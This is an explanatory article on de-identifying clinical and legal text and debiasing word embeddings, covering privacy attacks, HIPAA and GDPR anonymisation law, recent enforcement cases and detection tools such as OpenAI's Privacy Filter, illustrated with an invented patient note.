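# De-identifying text and debiasing word embeddings before training and inference

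## What does it mean to safeguard text before training and inference?

Text de-identification and the debiasing of word embeddings both alter language data before a model uses it, so that the data reveal less about particular people or the social groups they belong to. In de-identification, an editor or a program removes names, phone numbers and record numbers from a document or replaces them with invented ones. Debiasing mostly changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, to weaken associations such as the one between "nurse" and "woman". *How to keep text private?* (Sousa and Kern, 2022) groups both with several related techniques as data safeguarding methods. The term covers whatever an owner does to text or its embeddings before training, when a model learns from examples, or before inference, when the trained model processes something new.

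A hospital or court that wants to share documents with researchers needs a legal ground, most often the consent of the people described. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, a collection of 1,268 annotated judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, that consent is often impractical to obtain because the documents give no way to contact people or because there are too many of them. De-identifying the documents is an alternative, because text that no longer identifies anyone falls outside privacy law, though the test for that is strict and varies between jurisdictions.

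### One sentence on its way to a model

Take an invented line from a patient's file:

> Mrs Edith Parnell, 61, harbour pilot at Port Ellery, record 448213, came in on 4 March with a relapse of myasthenia gravis.

The name and the record number are direct identifiers, meaning each can identify a person on its own. *Man vs the machine* (2023) notes that names are an imperfect case, since two people can share one. Her age, sex, occupation, town and admission date are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify her alone but can do so together. Estimates from US census data suggest that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the population. If only one of Port Ellery's harbour pilots is a woman, "Mrs" and "harbour pilot at Port Ellery" identify Parnell as surely as her name does.

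Quasi-identifiers cannot all be listed in advance. Pilán and colleagues include an employer's name, the places someone has visited and the number of their criminal convictions, and treat the possible types as unbounded. The line between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers is not fixed either. A date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier, but according to *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), it works as a direct identifier in a small enough group.

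The hospital can first alter the sentence while it is still raw text. It can de-identify the line by masking a set list of items, which leaves "[NAME], 61, harbour pilot at Port Ellery, record [ID], came in on [DATE] with a relapse of myasthenia gravis". It can instead insert surrogates, which are realistic invented values, so that Mrs Parnell becomes Mrs Joan Tillery with a different record number. Anonymisation also requires removing the quasi-identifiers or making them vaguer: "A woman in her sixties who works in shipping came in this spring with a relapse of a neuromuscular disease." A researcher who studies illness among harbour pilots can no longer use that sentence, and every method of this kind makes the text less useful in some way. The hospital could also have a program rewrite the whole line, with or without random noise in the choice of words.

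Once the line joins thousands of others in a shared dataset, the owner can look for problems that no single note contains. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a set of court cases in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. A reader who knows that a person of that nationality is in the set learns that person's verdict without knowing which case is theirs. The owner can also rebalance the dataset, for instance by adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often beside "pilot".

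Next a program turns the words into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that words or texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To compute it, multiply the vectors position by position, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

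cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a toy model uses three numbers per word and has learned *nurse* = (1, 2, 2), *doctor* = (2, 2, 1) and *anchor* = (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The similarity of two words, on a scale from −1 to 1, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers divided by the product of their lengths, which is 9 here. For *nurse* and *doctor* it is (2 + 4 + 2)/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89. For *nurse* and *anchor* it is (2 − 4 + 2)/9 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom stands for gender or age alone. The information is spread over many of them, which makes it hard to remove cleanly.

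Older systems, such as word2vec and GloVe from the early 2010s, store one fixed vector per word, so "pilot" gets the same numbers in "harbour pilot" and in "pilot study". Contextual models, the best known being Google's BERT, compute a new vector for each word from the sentence around it, and sentence embeddings condense a whole passage into one vector. These have replaced fixed vectors in most systems, which changes what can leak. A fixed vector for "pilot" reflects how thousands of writers have used the word, including their assumption that pilots are men, but holds nothing about Edith Parnell, so the concern is mainly bias. (A note stored as a row of fixed vectors can still be read, because anyone with the published table can look the words up again.) A sentence embedding of Parnell's note is computed from the note itself, so it can carry her age, her job and her illness. At this stage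 the owner can add noise to the vectors, or transform them so that they reveal less about a chosen attribute.

Next, during training, the model adjusts its internal parameters to fit the data and can memorise parts of it. Engineers can add noise to the learning procedure, but this leaves the text unchanged, so it is a borderline case of the methods described here.

The last point at which text can be protected is inference, after the model has been trained. When a doctor elsewhere enters a new note and asks for a summary, the note is exposed to whoever runs the service. The doctor's hospital can mask identifiers in the query before sending it, or send an embedding with added noise instead of the words. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (2020) remarked that earlier work had generally considered the privacy of training data and neglected the privacy of inference data.

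### Where the category comes from

To organize an unsorted literature, the computer scientists Sousa and Kern ran 120 search strings through the main scientific databases. They retrieved 2,123 works and kept 63 that used neural networks or word embeddings and had appeared between 2016 and 2020. They sorted these into three categories: data safeguarding methods (27 works), trusted methods (14) and verification methods (22). Trusted methods protect the computation, for example by running a model on encrypted data or by leaving each user's data on the user's device. Verification methods check how far a document or a trained model exposes private information.

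The data safeguarding category has six groups. De-identification and anonymisation edit the words of a text, as shown above with Parnell's note. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that no one person's data can change the output much. Representation learning, in this setting, means training the program that produces embeddings to keep what a task needs and drop what is private. Debiasing weakens associations with social groups. Adversarial learning trains two networks in opposition. The first produces an embedding of the text, and the second learns to predict, for example, the author's gender from it. Each round of training adjusts the first network so that the second predicts worse but the embedding still works for the intended task.

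The six groups overlap. Debiasing is an aim, adversarial learning is a training technique, and differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, so one system can belong to several groups. The period covered ends before capable chatbots arrived. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models have since become tools for both owners and attackers, able to remove identifying details from a text and to work out from the remaining context whom it concerns. The six groups still describe what an owner can do, but what an attacker can do has changed much more.

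### Why debiasing sits beside privacy

Removing patients' names from text and removing gender stereotypes from word vectors belong together because embeddings can raise both privacy and fairness problems. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) points out that encoded text often captures a person's race or gender, which is a privacy concern and can also make models built on it unfair to some groups. Removing the attribute might address both problems, so the paper's method, FEDERATE, combines differential privacy with adversarial training. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) had earlier pursued "fairness by blindness", in which a fair classifier does not condition on the attribute at all, and noted that researchers working on private representations were removing the same information.

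In both efforts, deleting the attribute is not enough, because other features that correlate with it still predict it. For example, removing "Mrs" from a note does not hide the patient's sex if the note also mentions a hysterectomy.

The aims are still different. Privacy protects Edith Parnell, and it fails if a single reader links the note to her. Fairness concerns how a system treats a group, such as women or older patients, and it can fail without anyone being identified. A model trained on perfectly anonymous notes could still underrate women's pain if the doctors who wrote them did. Sousa and Kern note more generally that protected data can still produce biased predictions. Conversely, removing gender stereotypes from word vectors does not hide a record number.

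*Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) tested whether making a language model more private also makes it less biased, and vice versa. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a corpus of books. Some versions used differential privacy. Others used one of two debiasing methods: adding copies of training sentences with gendered words swapped, or randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout). Differential privacy had a negligible effect on bias or none. Neither debiasing method reduced leakage of the training data, which the researchers measured by attacking the models. The version trained on swapped sentences leaked the most, plausibly because it saw nearly the same sentence twice. This was a weak test of debiasing, since the model was small, dropout increased bias, and swapping had mixed effects on it.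 The results are still good evidence that improving privacy or fairness does not automatically improve the other.

The two can also conflict. *Equity and Privacy* (2021) gives the example of Holikachuk, an Alaskan language with five known speakers. Any dataset that truly protects those five people has to hide that they speak it, which also removes any benefit the data might have brought them as a group. Larger minorities face a milder form of the same loss as the protection gets stronger. Protection can also be unequal. Ekstrand, Joshaghani and Mehrpouyan (2018), in *Privacy for All*, complained that researchers seldom ask whether a privacy scheme protects people in every group equally well.

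To find out whether a model treats women worse, an auditor has to know which records concern women, but privacy rules often prevent auditors from getting that information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) suggests that language models could infer the missing demographic details so that the audit can go ahead. This may well be useful, but privacy researchers count the same kind of inference as an attack.

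### What an attacker holds and wants

Attacks on safeguarded text differ in what the attacker starts with and hopes to learn. In re-identification, the attacker has a de-identified text and some outside knowledge, and wants the name of the person the text is about. In the best-known case, Netflix published film ratings with the subscribers' names removed, and researchers matched some of the subscribers to public reviews on IMDb. Someone who has read about Port Ellery's only female harbour pilot in the local paper could do the same with Parnell's note.

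In attribute inference, an attacker uses a text or its embedding to infer a personal characteristic that the text does not state, such as age or location, without needing a name. Removing the names of people mentioned in the text does not protect the author, who is often the target. Writing style alone can predict some demographic traits better than chance, so unsigned clinical notes might disclose something about the doctor as well as the patients.

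An attacker who obtains only the embeddings may try embedding inversion, reconstructing the text or some of its words from the vectors. Suppose a hospital keeps its notes on its own computers but stores their sentence embeddings with an outside company that runs the hospital's search engine. A thief who copies the company's database might try to recover "harbour pilot" and "myasthenia gravis" from the embeddings.

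The remaining attacks target the finished model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular record, can query the model, and wants to know whether that record was in the training data. In a simple version described by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker looks at the model's error on the record. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually low error suggests that the record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the model was trained only on records of patients with myasthenia gravis, showing that Parnell's record was in the training set reveals her diagnosis.

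Training data extraction goes further, since the attacker starts with little more than access to the model and tries to recover the text itself. A common approach is to type the opening words of a passage that may have been in the training data and let the model continue. NIST describes models that completed such openings with email addresses, phone numbers and locations. It reports that some models output details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attached them to the wrong person. Larger models are more likely to reproduce training text exactly, and attackers can extract more when they start with more specific details.

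## When does de-identified text count as anonymous in law?

A data owner's location partly determines which of these attacks they have to guard against. An American hospital can satisfy the law by removing a fixed list of identifiers from a note, while a European hospital has to consider who might still recognise the patient, and how.

### The American list and the American expert

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs the health data that US hospitals, insurers and their contractors hold. Its Privacy Rule stops applying to a record once the holder has properly de-identified it, as TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains. The US Department of Health and Human Services recognises two methods, Safe Harbor and expert determination, in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health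 Information*.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; every part of a date except the year; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric data such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Ages up to 89 can stay, and so can the first three digits of a postal code if enough people live in the area. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members (Henry, 2024, *HIPAA De-Identification Guide*). It must have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone.

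Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone using the data and other reasonably available information. John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* quotes this test. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the hospital can share the result of either method without a data use agreement.

Both routes apply to free text, which HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) addresses in a separate question. A phone number in the middle of a sentence counts just as much as one in a database column. But free text can meet the list of identifiers far more easily than the risk test. Software that searches notes for the listed items misses some of them, but its operator knows what to look for. An expert who assesses a table can count how many patients share each combination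 of birth year, sex and state, then merge categories until no group is too small. Free text has no columns to count, and any clause might contain a detail that matches a newspaper story, so the expert would have to read every note looking for such details.

After Safe Harbor, Edith Parnell's note might look like this:

> Mrs [NAME], 61, harbour pilot at [TOWN], record [NUMBER], came in on [DATE] with a relapse of myasthenia gravis.

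"Mrs" stays because sex is not on the list. Her age, occupation and diagnosis stay too. Arguably, the catch-all requires removing "harbour pilot", since a job that only one woman in the area holds is a unique identifying characteristic. But an editor with several thousand notes to clean is unlikely to know how many women pilot ships there, and will probably leave the words in.

### Anonymous for whom?

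The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. It covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Suppose the hospital replaces Parnell's name with the code P-0931 and keeps a table linking the code to her. This is pseudonymisation, and the note is still personal data for the hospital. It was less clear whether the note is also personal data for a recipient who never sees the table.

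The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about this. The EDPS decided in their favour, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision.

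On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the Court still agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. Pseudonymisation can prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying the people concerned, so the same comment could be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte. This doctrine is called the relative approach, as in the title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*.

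The ruling gives owners of text less freedom than it may seem to. The Court held that an opinion necessarily relates to its author because it expresses their thinking, so a written comment about a bank is also information about the person who wrote it. It also held that the duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depends on whether the data is personal for the collecting organisation at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could never have identified them.

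### The draft European guidelines

National regulators coordinate their reading of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board. The Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, dated 7 July 2026, update a 2014 opinion and work the SRB ruling into a general test. The Board invited comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026.

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody relevant could identify the person it relates to by means reasonably likely to be used. The likelihood of identification can be above zero but must be insignificant in reality, for instance because it would take disproportionate time and money or because the law effectively prevents it. A contractual promise does not count as a legal prohibition. The Board also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, since motives change and people identify others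 by accident. The people who might identify someone include neighbours, colleagues, journalists and criminals as well as the intended recipient.

Whether data count as anonymous depends on whether the party that decides how to use them can identify the patients. If a hospital sends coded records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, the Board would consider the institute's ability to identify patients. But if the recipient only processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability counts. A hospital that pays an outside company to summarise de-identified notes therefore can't call them anonymous merely because the company doesn't know who the patients are.

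An owner can carry out the assessment in two ways. In the contextual approach, the owner considers separately what each relevant party could obtain and do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the owner may overlook a party's abilities and wrongly declare the data anonymous. In the simplified approach, the owner ignores differences between the parties and considers whether anyone could identify a person. This is more cautious, but the owner may treat anonymous data as personal. The Board suggests that an owner can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one if the data fails.

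Either way, the owner applies three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single person. A record is everything in the data known to concern the same individual, so ten notes about one patient count together, and longer records are more likely to be unique.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Data is likely to pass if it exists nowhere else and does not correlate with similar information from other contexts.
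- No Inference: nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population at large.

The Board offers a test for whether a conclusion about someone relies on their data. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without that person's records, and A the anonymisation process. The conclusion comes from the person's own records if it follows only from A(D), and from facts about people in general if a reader can draw it equally well from A(D) and A(D′). Differential privacy uses a similar comparison. In one of the Board's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and concludes that a new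 applicant is a bad risk. The dataset can still pass the test, even if the conclusion is unwelcome to the applicant, because the applicant was never in the data.

The Board applies the same reasoning to AI models and synthetic data. If someone can prompt a model with known facts about a person and elicit new ones that are specific and meaningful, the model fails the third criterion. The Board also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of collecting scattered public information and running identification techniques. Data already released as anonymous becomes personal again once identification is no longer unlikely, so the Board recommends periodic reassessment.

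### Parnell's note against the three criteria

The Board's worked examples mostly involve tables, location tracks and statistics, but its definition of a record also covers a paragraph of prose. Suppose the hospital adds Parnell's stripped note to a collection of 5,000 and gives the collection to an independent university group.

The note fails No Record Isolation because no other note in the collection describes a 61-year-old woman who pilots ships and has myasthenia gravis. Nearly all clinical notes, except very short ones, would fail for the same reason.

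It probably fails No Linkage too. The town was removed under Safe Harbor, but the group knows which hospital sent the notes and which port is nearby. It could find her name in a local newspaper profile of the port's only woman pilot, and the Board counts a web search as a means of identification.

Anyone who makes that match learns that the woman in the paper has myasthenia gravis. This conclusion is specific, and it is meaningful because it could affect her job and nobody could draw it from the collection without her note, so the note also fails No Inference.

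Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous. If a record is unique, the owner has to test whether someone could use it, alone or with linked data, to single out a person. If a record links to another dataset, the owner tests the combined information against the three criteria again. If the combined information passes, the data can still be anonymous. If it leads directly to a person, the data is not anonymous, unless the owner has so far used the simplified approach and can show under the contextual approach that no relevant party could make the link.

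Under the contextual approach, some data can count as anonymous. The Board describes a research institute with a well-protected table of diagnoses, listed by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Several people share each combination, so only someone who already knows that a given patient is in the table can learn that patient's diagnosis. Even allowing for hackers and misdirected emails, the institute concludes that the patient's friends and family are extremely unlikely to receive the table. Parnell's note is harder to treat as anonymous, because her combination of details is so rare that a reader can find her without knowing in advance that she was a patient, and anyone can read the newspaper.

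Her note would also affect the other 4,999. Under the draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous records counts as personal data as a whole unless the holder handles the parts separately. This rule is severe for free text, because one odd anecdote can bring a whole collection back under the GDPR. The vaguer version, about a woman in her sixties who works in shipping, may still be the only such note in the collection, and so could fail the first criterion. But it could still be anonymous, because it fits many women outside the collection.

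### A fine for data that was not anonymous

On 23 September 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined the Italian arm of IQVIA, a multinational health-data company, €7 million over a database of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority rejected IQVIA's claim that the data was anonymous because patients could be singled out. Each patient had a persistent code that allowed IQVIA to follow them over time, and the database combined this code with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data. It also held directly identifying information on roughly 3,370 people.

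IQVIA commissioned an add-on that extracted the records from the doctors' practice software, and in return the doctors received their software subscriptions free, according to Rijo's *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (2026). The authority gave IQVIA 120 days to make the processing lawful, if it wants to continue, or to leave the anonymisation to the doctors. On 2 October IQVIA reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

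The French regulator, CNIL, had already fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May, mainly for breaking the conditions on which it had authorised two similar databases. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), IQVIA argued that the SRB ruling made its data anonymous. CNIL rejected this because of each patient's unique code, the depth of the data and the possibility of combining it with public sources. It added that, before the ruling, IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal.

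These were mostly coded records rather than narrative notes, but collections of notes often carry a patient code too, so that researchers can follow one person through several visits. HIPAA permits such a code if the hospital does not derive it from information about the patient and does not disclose how to reverse it. The Italian and French regulators both gave a persistent code as one of their main reasons for calling the data personal.

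### Twenty million conversations

In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US court had to decide whether de-identification was enough to let the publishers obtain ChatGPT conversations as evidence. According to OpenAI's later court objection (2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. In July they asked the court to order 120 million. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million instead, after removing personal information with its own tool. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to hand over only the chats that a keyword search connected to the publishers' work.

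OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200. OpenAI also pointed out that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters and ask about their immigration status. It had an interest in disclosing less, but such chats can describe the user in detail without containing a name.

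Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered production of the whole sample in November 2025. She relied on three safeguards together: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order that limits what the publishers may do with the chats. She refused to reconsider in December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The judges had to decide whether the safeguards protected users well enough for the chats to go to a restricted group of recipients, which did not require finding that the chats were anonymous. Publishing them would need a different justification.

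The sample has since become evidence on the main dispute. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to a brief of 23 October 2026 described in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling as of 2 November.

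## How does software find and replace identifiers, and how many does it miss?

A hospital that removes the 18 identifiers on the American list must first find them, which is hard in free text because a phone number can appear beside a lab result with the same number of digits. Large hospitals hold millions of notes, too many for staff to reread, so software finds the identifiers and usually replaces them.

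### Patterns and word lists

Early programs followed rules written by hand. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) described one that used look-up tables, regular expressions and simple rules of thumb. A look-up table lists known names, towns or hospitals, and the program flags any word that appears in it. A regular expression is a template for a string of characters. "The word *record* followed by six digits" would catch 448213 in Edith Parnell's note, and "a number followed by a month" would catch 4 March. Rules of thumb deal with words the lists don't settle, for example by flagging a capitalised word after "Mrs".

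Templates suit identifiers with a fixed form. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Templates alone found 57.4% of the identifiers, and 96.4% of their removals were correct. Adding a general-purpose name recogniser raised the share found to 77.3%, but about two in three removals were wrong because the recogniser mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names.

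Handwritten rules can still do very well in the place they were written for but miss more elsewhere. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) cites Philter, a rule-based program that the University of California, San Francisco has used to give more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million notes. Outside auditors found no leftover identifiers except dates. DEDUCE, a Dutch program with rules written for one institution, found only 75.9% of the identifying text in notes from Antwerp University Hospital.

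### Labelling every token

Later systems learn from examples. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a label. In the basic scheme, B marks the beginning of an identifier, I a token inside it, and O a token outside any identifier. Many systems add E for the last token of an identifier and S for an identifier that is a single token long. Every label except O also carries a category, so part of Parnell's note comes out like this:

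| Mrs | Edith | Parnell | , | record | 448213 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-name | E-name | O | O | S-number |

A network trained on annotated notes can use the surrounding words to tell whether "May" is a month or a patient, which a word list can't do. In 2017 Dernoncourt and others applied recurrent neural networks to patient notes. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them, so its label for "Parnell" can depend on the "Mrs" two tokens earlier. Transformers have since become the standard choice. They compare each token directly with the tokens around it, so information from a distant word doesn't have to pass through a long chain of updates. The usual test was a series of competitions called the i2b2 shared tasks, in which research teams ran their programs on the same hand-annotated medical notes. Neural systems raised the scores to the high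 nineties out of 100.

The newest approach uses a general language model with no training for the task. The user gives the model instructions, often the list of 18 identifiers with an example of each, and it returns the note with the identifiers replaced.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the real identifiers that the software finds. Precision is the share of its removals that were real identifiers. Suppose a note contains 50 identifiers and the software removes 60 items, 48 of them correctly. Its recall is 48/50, or 96%, and its precision is 48/60, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a single number:

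F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 2 × 0.80 × 0.96 / 1.76, or about 87%. F1 weights a missed name and a needless deletion equally. That suits few owners of sensitive text, because a missed name can expose a patient, while a needless deletion only makes the note less useful.

The scores also depend on what researchers count. If a program removes Parnell's name in nine places out of ten, its recall is 90%, but the text still names her. In the European court judgments of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, an applicant usually appears by name once, then a median of 17 more times by role, for instance as "the applicant". Some evaluators therefore count a person as protected only if the software replaced every mention.

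### A worked system: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free detection model, and its model card in April. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the text doesn't have to leave its owner's machine.

OpenAI first trained its model for finding identifiers as an ordinary text generator, which predicts each token from the ones before it. It then replaced the output layer, which scored possible next tokens, with one that scores labels, and changed the model so that each token can draw on 128 tokens on either side. Finally, it trained the model on labelled examples, some synthetic and some from public datasets, using a model from the GPT-5 family to label the public datasets that had no labels. The finished model labels a whole text in one pass. Its layers use only 4 of their 128 sub-networks for each token, so about 50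 million parameters are active at a time.

Privacy Filter detects eight categories: private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets" such as passwords. Each category has four labels (B, I, E and S), and adding the O label makes 33 in total. No category covers "61", "harbour pilot" or "myasthenia gravis", so Privacy Filter would leave those words in Parnell's note even if it made no errors.

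If the model simply chose the best label for each token, the results could contradict each other. Take these invented probabilities:

| | S-name | B-name | E-name | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Parnell | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Privacy Filter chooses the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, not the best label for each token separately. In "Edith Parnell", the best label for "Edith" is S, a complete one-token name, and the best for "Parnell" is E, the last token of a longer name. Privacy Filter discards this sequence because E can't follow S. B (the first token of a name) then E scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while S then O (not part of an identifier) scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the program correctly marks "Edith Parnell" as one name. (The real decoder adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities.) Users can also adjust the scoring so that the program starts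 an identifier more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision.

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual benchmark, the model reached 98.0% recall, 94.0% precision and an F1 of 96.0%, counted by tokens. On SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, its F1 was only 54.5%. OpenAI then trained it further on SPY's own examples:

| Share of SPY training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
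|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Part of this gain comes from learning SPY's labelling conventions. Its annotators labelled only details about the person asking the question, so correctly detecting someone else's name counts as an error.

OpenAI also measured how much the model relies on nearby clues. The model found 91.9% of phone numbers when words such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57.4% when they came just after, and 31.8% when there were none. It found only 21% to 41% of addresses across the same three cases. Spelling out digits as words or inserting odd spaces reduced recall to about two thirds. Clinicians' shorthand has few nearby clues, which may be one reason models like this do worse on real notes than on benchmarks.

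*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance. It lists uncommon names, regional naming customs, initials and unfamiliar types of identifier among the things the model is likely to miss, and recommends human review for medical and legal text. Users have to retrain the model to change what counts as private and can't do it with an instruction. The card was reissued in August with the same figures.

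Independent tests support this caution. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 benchmarks and compared it with Presidio on some of them. Presidio is an open-source toolkit, begun at Microsoft, that combines a general name recogniser with built-in detectors for items such as card and phone numbers. On one synthetic benchmark, Presidio in its default configuration had an F1 of 43.1%, against 85.5% for Privacy Filter. On SPY's medical questions, Presidio scored 27.3% and Privacy Filter 46.4%. Privacy Filter did best on emails and phone numbers, which have fairly consistent formats, and worst on people's names, with an average F1 of 40%.

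Real notes were even harder to de-identify. Hellemans and colleagues measured 72.1% recall for Privacy Filter on 300 Dutch hospital notes. On 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, the software also deleted 11.5% of the non-identifying text.

### What goes in place of an identifier

Once the software has found the identifiers, the owner has to decide what to do with them. Here is an invented note with several dates:

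> Mrs Edith Parnell, record 448213, noticed double vision on 2 March and came in on 4 March. Dr Okafor saw her on 9 March. Mrs Parnell went home on 12 March.

Deletion leaves something barely readable:

> Mrs, record, noticed double vision on and came in on. Dr saw her on. Mrs went home on.

Category tags keep the grammar:

> Mrs [NAME], record [ID], noticed double vision on [DATE] and came in on [DATE]. Dr [NAME] saw her on [DATE]. Mrs [NAME] went home on [DATE].

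A reader still can't tell how long she stayed, or whether the patient who went home is the one who came in. Surrogates and shifted dates restore both:

> Mrs Joan Tillery, record 730958, noticed double vision on 11 April and came in on 13 April. Dr Lindqvist saw her on 18 April. Mrs Tillery went home on 21 April.

The software has moved every date forward by 40 days, so the stay still lasts eight days. Each patient should have a different offset, and the owner has to keep it secret. Anyone who learns one true date, for instance from a newspaper report of an accident, can subtract to find the offset and recover all of that patient's other dates.

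Real notes also contain vaguer dates. MedDeID, the Dutch system that Hellemans and colleagues built, turns "May 2023" into the range 1 to 31 May and shifts both ends. A ten-day shift gives 11 May to 10 June, which the program writes as "May/June 2023". It also keeps more precise ages for small children, since a paediatrician learns little from "0 years old" about a two-month-old. It still fails on some unusual formats. Counting errors in both detection and replacement, it mishandled 3.4% of dates and ages in hospital notes and 6.0% in general-practice notes.

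To give a person the same surrogate throughout, the software has to link the mentions of that person. One method runs each name through a function with a secret key and uses the result to pick the surrogate. The same name then always gets the same surrogate, and nobody without the key can repeat the calculation. But the function uses only the spelling, so "Weber" and "Kay Weber" get different surrogates even when they refer to the same person, and two unrelated people called Weber get the same one.

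### Hiding a missed name in plain sight

Suppose the software misses the name in the note's last sentence, "Mrs Parnell went home". Among category tags, the name would stand out as the only real one in the note, but among surrogates a reader has no obvious way to tell that it is real. Using surrogates to conceal missed names in this way is called "hiding in plain sight".

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested whether replacing the identifiers that software finds with realistic surrogates hides the ones it misses. Two trained chart readers and an informatics specialist looked for real identifiers in 31 oncology and 50 family-practice notes that an automated system had de-identified. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the identifiers that the system had missed. If that held generally, a system with 94% recall would miss 6 in every 100 identifiers, and readers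 could pick out 0.6 in every 100, for an effective recall of 99.4%.

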